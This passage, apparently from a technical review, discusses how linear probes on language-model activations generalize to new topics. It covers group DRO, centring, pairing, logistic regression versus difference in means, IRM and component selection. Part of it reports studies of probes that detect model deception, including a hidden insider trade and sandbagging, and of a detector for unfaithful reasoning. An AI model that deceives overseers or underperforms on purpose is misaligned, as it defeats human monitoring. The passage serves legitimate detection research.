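If all domains are similar enough, d is 1, and a modest number of domains is enough. In the worst case, d grows in proportion to the number of coordinates a linear probe uses. The theory then gives no useful guarantee for a probe with 4,096 coordinates and a few dozen training datasets. Such a probe can still transfer, but only because real topics have more in common than they would in the worst case.

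Choosing the classifier whose worst error in any domain is smallest also avoids a problem with pooled training data. Dwork and colleagues compare a classifier with 30% error in every domain to one with no errors in half the domains and 50% error in the rest. Pooled training selects the second because its average error is lower, at 25%, even though it performs at chance in half the domains.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) also focuses on the group in the training data on which the probe performs worst. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that group DRO cannot protect a difficult group missing from the training data. If groups are very small, their error estimates are noisy, and the method may fit that noise.

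### Subtracting topic averages and pairing examples

Centring means subtracting each topic's average activation from all of its examples. This addresses two faults. The first is that the topic can predict the label, as it would if 90% of statements about cities but only 10% of those about elements were true, with equally many statements about each. The second is that scores can shift when the topic changes.

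| Statement | Original activation | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| True, about cities | (6, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| False, about cities | (4, 0) | (−1.8, 0) |
| True, about elements | (−5, 1) | (0, 1.8) |
| False, about elements | (−5, −1) | (0, −0.2) |

Before centring, the pooled difference in means is (9, 1), which mostly measures whether a statement is about cities. After centring, it is (0.36, 0.36), which gives equal weight to truth in both topics.

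But centring does not change the direction of truth in either topic. The topic-wise differences are (2, 0) and (0, 2) before and after centring, so their alignment score remains 0. A probe trained on centred city statements still gives true and false element statements the same score. Yang and colleagues' formula for the error on a new topic assumes perfect centring, and the error still depends on the alignment score.

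The topic average is also a poor threshold when labels are unbalanced. In the table, true city statements lie only 0.2 from zero, while false ones lie 1.8 from it, so a little noise would make many true statements look false. Subtracting the midpoint between the true and false averages avoids this problem, but finding the midpoint requires labels or a balanced sample.

Pairing each true statement with a false one from the same topic has a similar effect. If every topic has the same number of pairs, the average difference in this example is (1, 1). This again combines the two truth directions without aligning them.

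Pairing more similar statements, such as two about the same city, also makes the estimate of the concept's direction more precise when there are few examples, because more of the unrelated variation cancels out.

However, variation that cancels within training pairs is still present when the probe scores a single statement. In the earlier example, truth moved activations along (1, 0), and sentence length varied along (1, 1). If both statements in each pair have the same length, every difference is (2, 0). A logistic regression trained on these differences learns (1, 0), even though (1, −1) would separate individual statements better. Pairing can therefore make the probe a better description of the concept but a worse classifier.

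### Difference in means or logistic regression?

The choice of fitting method affects how much a probe relies on cues that accompany the concept. Unlike difference in means, logistic regression takes into account how much the coordinates vary. If activations in both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, and there is enough data, its direction approaches

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

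A small difference can therefore receive a large weight if it is very reliable. Suppose truth changes the first coordinate by 2, and that coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. In the training data, a misleading cue also changes the second coordinate by 0.4, and that coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Difference in means gives w = (2, 0.4), whereas logistic regression gives w = (2, 40).

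| Test data | Difference in means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar topics | 85% | 99% |
| New topic without the cue | 84% | 67% |
| New topic where the cue reverses | 83% | 9% |

Difference in means transfers better here because it gives the cue little weight. If the cue were the larger of the two differences, both methods would rely on it.

Logistic regression transfers better when it cancels a source of variation that is the same in every topic, as sentence length could be in the earlier example.

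Regularised logistic regression lies between ordinary logistic regression and difference in means, because regularisation makes the probe rely less on very small differences. With balanced classes and very strong regularisation, logistic regression gives the same direction as difference in means.

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* compared both methods on the same eight test datasets:

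| Model | Training data | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B-chat | TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| Llama 2-7B-chat | 14 other groups of tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Llama 2-7B-chat | The same, plus related datasets | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama 2-7B-chat | The same, plus the tested dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 2-13B-chat | 14 other groups of tasks | 72.6% | 73.9% |
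| Mistral-7B | 14 other groups of tasks | 72.2% | 77.1% |

When the researchers trained probes on many datasets and tested them on a new group of tasks, difference in means did better than logistic regression in all three models. Logistic regression improved far more when the training data included examples from the tested dataset, which suggests that it made more use of features specific to that dataset. The researchers measured accuracy with the threshold fixed at zero, so shifts in the scores may also have contributed to the differences.

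No method is consistently best in other studies. In Bürger and colleagues' experiments, logistic regression did slightly better on new topics but much worse on role-played lies. On medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* found that difference in means matched logistic regression.

Logistic regression can also give unstable directions. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten probes for toxic comments, each on a different set of 500 examples from the same dataset. The average cosine similarity between their weight vectors was only 0.25.

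If each direction consisted of a common part and an independent error, its cosine with the common part would be 0.5. Averaging all ten directions would raise the cosine to about 0.88. But the average would still include any misleading cue found throughout the dataset.

### Penalising differences between topics

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) discourages a probe from using cues whose strength varies between training environments, which could be topics. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes how it adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. For a linear probe, let L_k(c) be the average loss on topic k after we multiply every score by c. IRM then minimises

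Σ_k [L_k(1) + λ L_k′(1)²]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope L_k′(1) is zero when no small rescaling would improve the scores on topic k.

Suppose a cue predicts truth almost perfectly for cities but only weakly for elements. A probe that relies on it should give more extreme probabilities for cities than for elements. No single scaling of the probe's output is best for both topics, so the IRM penalty is positive. But if the cue is equally useful in every training topic, the penalty does not discourage its use.

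The method can also fail to isolate a shared direction. In the model of a partly shared concept, a difference-in-means probe trained on nine topics separates true from false statements equally well in all nine. The same scale therefore suits every topic, so the penalty is zero even though the probe still uses the topics' private directions.

By the earlier calculation, this probe scores 92% on the training topics and 76% on a new topic, while a probe that uses only the shared direction scores 84% on both. IRM and group DRO would therefore select the probe that transfers worse.

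Earlier theoretical work on such failures, mentioned in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026), found that IRM's success depends on how many training environments there are and how many dimensions the misleading features have. The example above has as many private directions as training topics.

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tests invariance training on a language model's internal states. It trains a neural network to detect whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The method combines IRM with domain-adversarial training, in which one network is trained to predict the environment while another learns features that make this prediction difficult.

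The new detector gave 64% fewer inconsistent verdicts on equivalent versions of the same reasoning than the best existing detector trained once. It scored 0.72 on the researchers' overall measure of robustness, compared with 0.67 for the existing detector, but an ensemble that combined four runs of an ordinary detector scored 0.71. To keep its error guarantee, the new detector gave no verdict on 51% of cases. When it and the ensemble judged the same share of cases, they scored 0.64 and 0.62, and the difference was not statistically significant.

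Training on three or four language models improved transfer to other models somewhat, raising the AUROC on them to 0.65 and narrowing the gap with familiar models from 0.18 to 0.14. IRM contributed more to this improvement than the other parts of the method that the researchers tested.

These results warrant caution because the study lists Claude 3 and GPT-4o among the tested models, and the detector needs internal states that outside researchers cannot read from those two.

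As noted earlier, a more flexible classifier did not solve the problem for Azizian and colleagues either.

### Keeping only some components

Another remedy is to remove the parts of the activations that lead a probe to use features of its training dataset. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) tested this with deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes were trained only on role-played deception and tested on three datasets, which covered a report to a manager about an insider trade, answers to the manager's follow-up question, and sandbagging.

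The researchers averaged the activations at layer 15 over each reply. A logistic regression trained on all coordinates of the role-play activations had AUROCs of 0.706 on the reports, 0.874 on the follow-up answers and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then trained new probes on the test datasets, using only the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations. The AUROCs rose to 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The components therefore contained enough information to separate the classes, but the role-play probe had learned a direction that did not transfer.

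To find a better subset, they started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved the AUROC on labeled examples from the test dataset. They still fitted the probe's weights only to role play. They stopped when no addition improved the AUROC by more than 0.001, having selected an average of 15 components for the reports, 8 for the follow-up answers and 14 for sandbagging.

| Probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
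|---|---|---|
| Trained on role play, all coordinates | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third row is an upper bound rather than a fair test of transfer, because Yoo and Skapars chose the probe's components using labeled examples from the target dataset. They then tested the probe on other examples from that dataset. A researcher facing an unknown kind of deception would not have such labels, and one who did could train a probe on them directly.

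The chosen components also differed between targets. When the researchers repeated the search with all the target data, it selected sets of 13, 7 and 14 components, and only five components appeared in more than one set. Much of the improvement may therefore come from adapting the probe to each target rather than from finding what all kinds of deception share.

Choosing components by their weight in the role-play probe did no better than using all coordinates. Choosing them by their weight in a probe trained on the target worked well for the reports but gave an AUROC below 0.5 on sandbagging. A component that separates the classes in the target can still worsen the predictions of a probe whose weights come from role play.

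The second row of the table is a fairer test, because the method used no target data. For each component, a language model read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. It then described the contrast between them and rated how likely that contrast was to apply elsewhere. The researchers ran this step twice and kept the 19 components that received the highest rating given in both runs.

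This closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the upper bound on the reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. Using the 19 components with the most variation gave much worse results on both tasks, so reducing the number of components does not by itself explain the improvement. On the follow-up answers, the original probe was already good enough that most methods gave similar results.

Three of the five components shared by more than one target were among the 19 selected. Random ratings would have included at least three of the five about 5% of the time. This is modest evidence that the language model recognised more general contrasts. The experiment used one language model and one training dataset, and the researchers did not change the selected components to see whether the model used them.

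Choosing individual neurons can fail for the same reason as choosing components by their weight in the training data. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) selected neurons that predicted false answers in one of six domains. Their AUROC averaged 0.783 in the same domain but 0.563 in the others.

### Removing a nonlinear function

If nonlinear functions weaken the alignment between contexts, removing one could also improve probes. Yang and colleagues tested this in the Gemma 4 E2B experiment described earlier by replacing GELU, the nonlinear function in the last layer, with a function that returns its input unchanged.

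Probe accuracy on new word pairs improved or stayed the same for 17 of the 18 translation contrasts. On average, it rose about 1 percentage point from 94.4%, which removed roughly a sixth of the errors.

The theory does not cover GELU, and the test used new words in the same pairs of languages, not new topics. A more direct test for truth would train probes on statements about cities and test them on statements about elements, with and without the nonlinear function.
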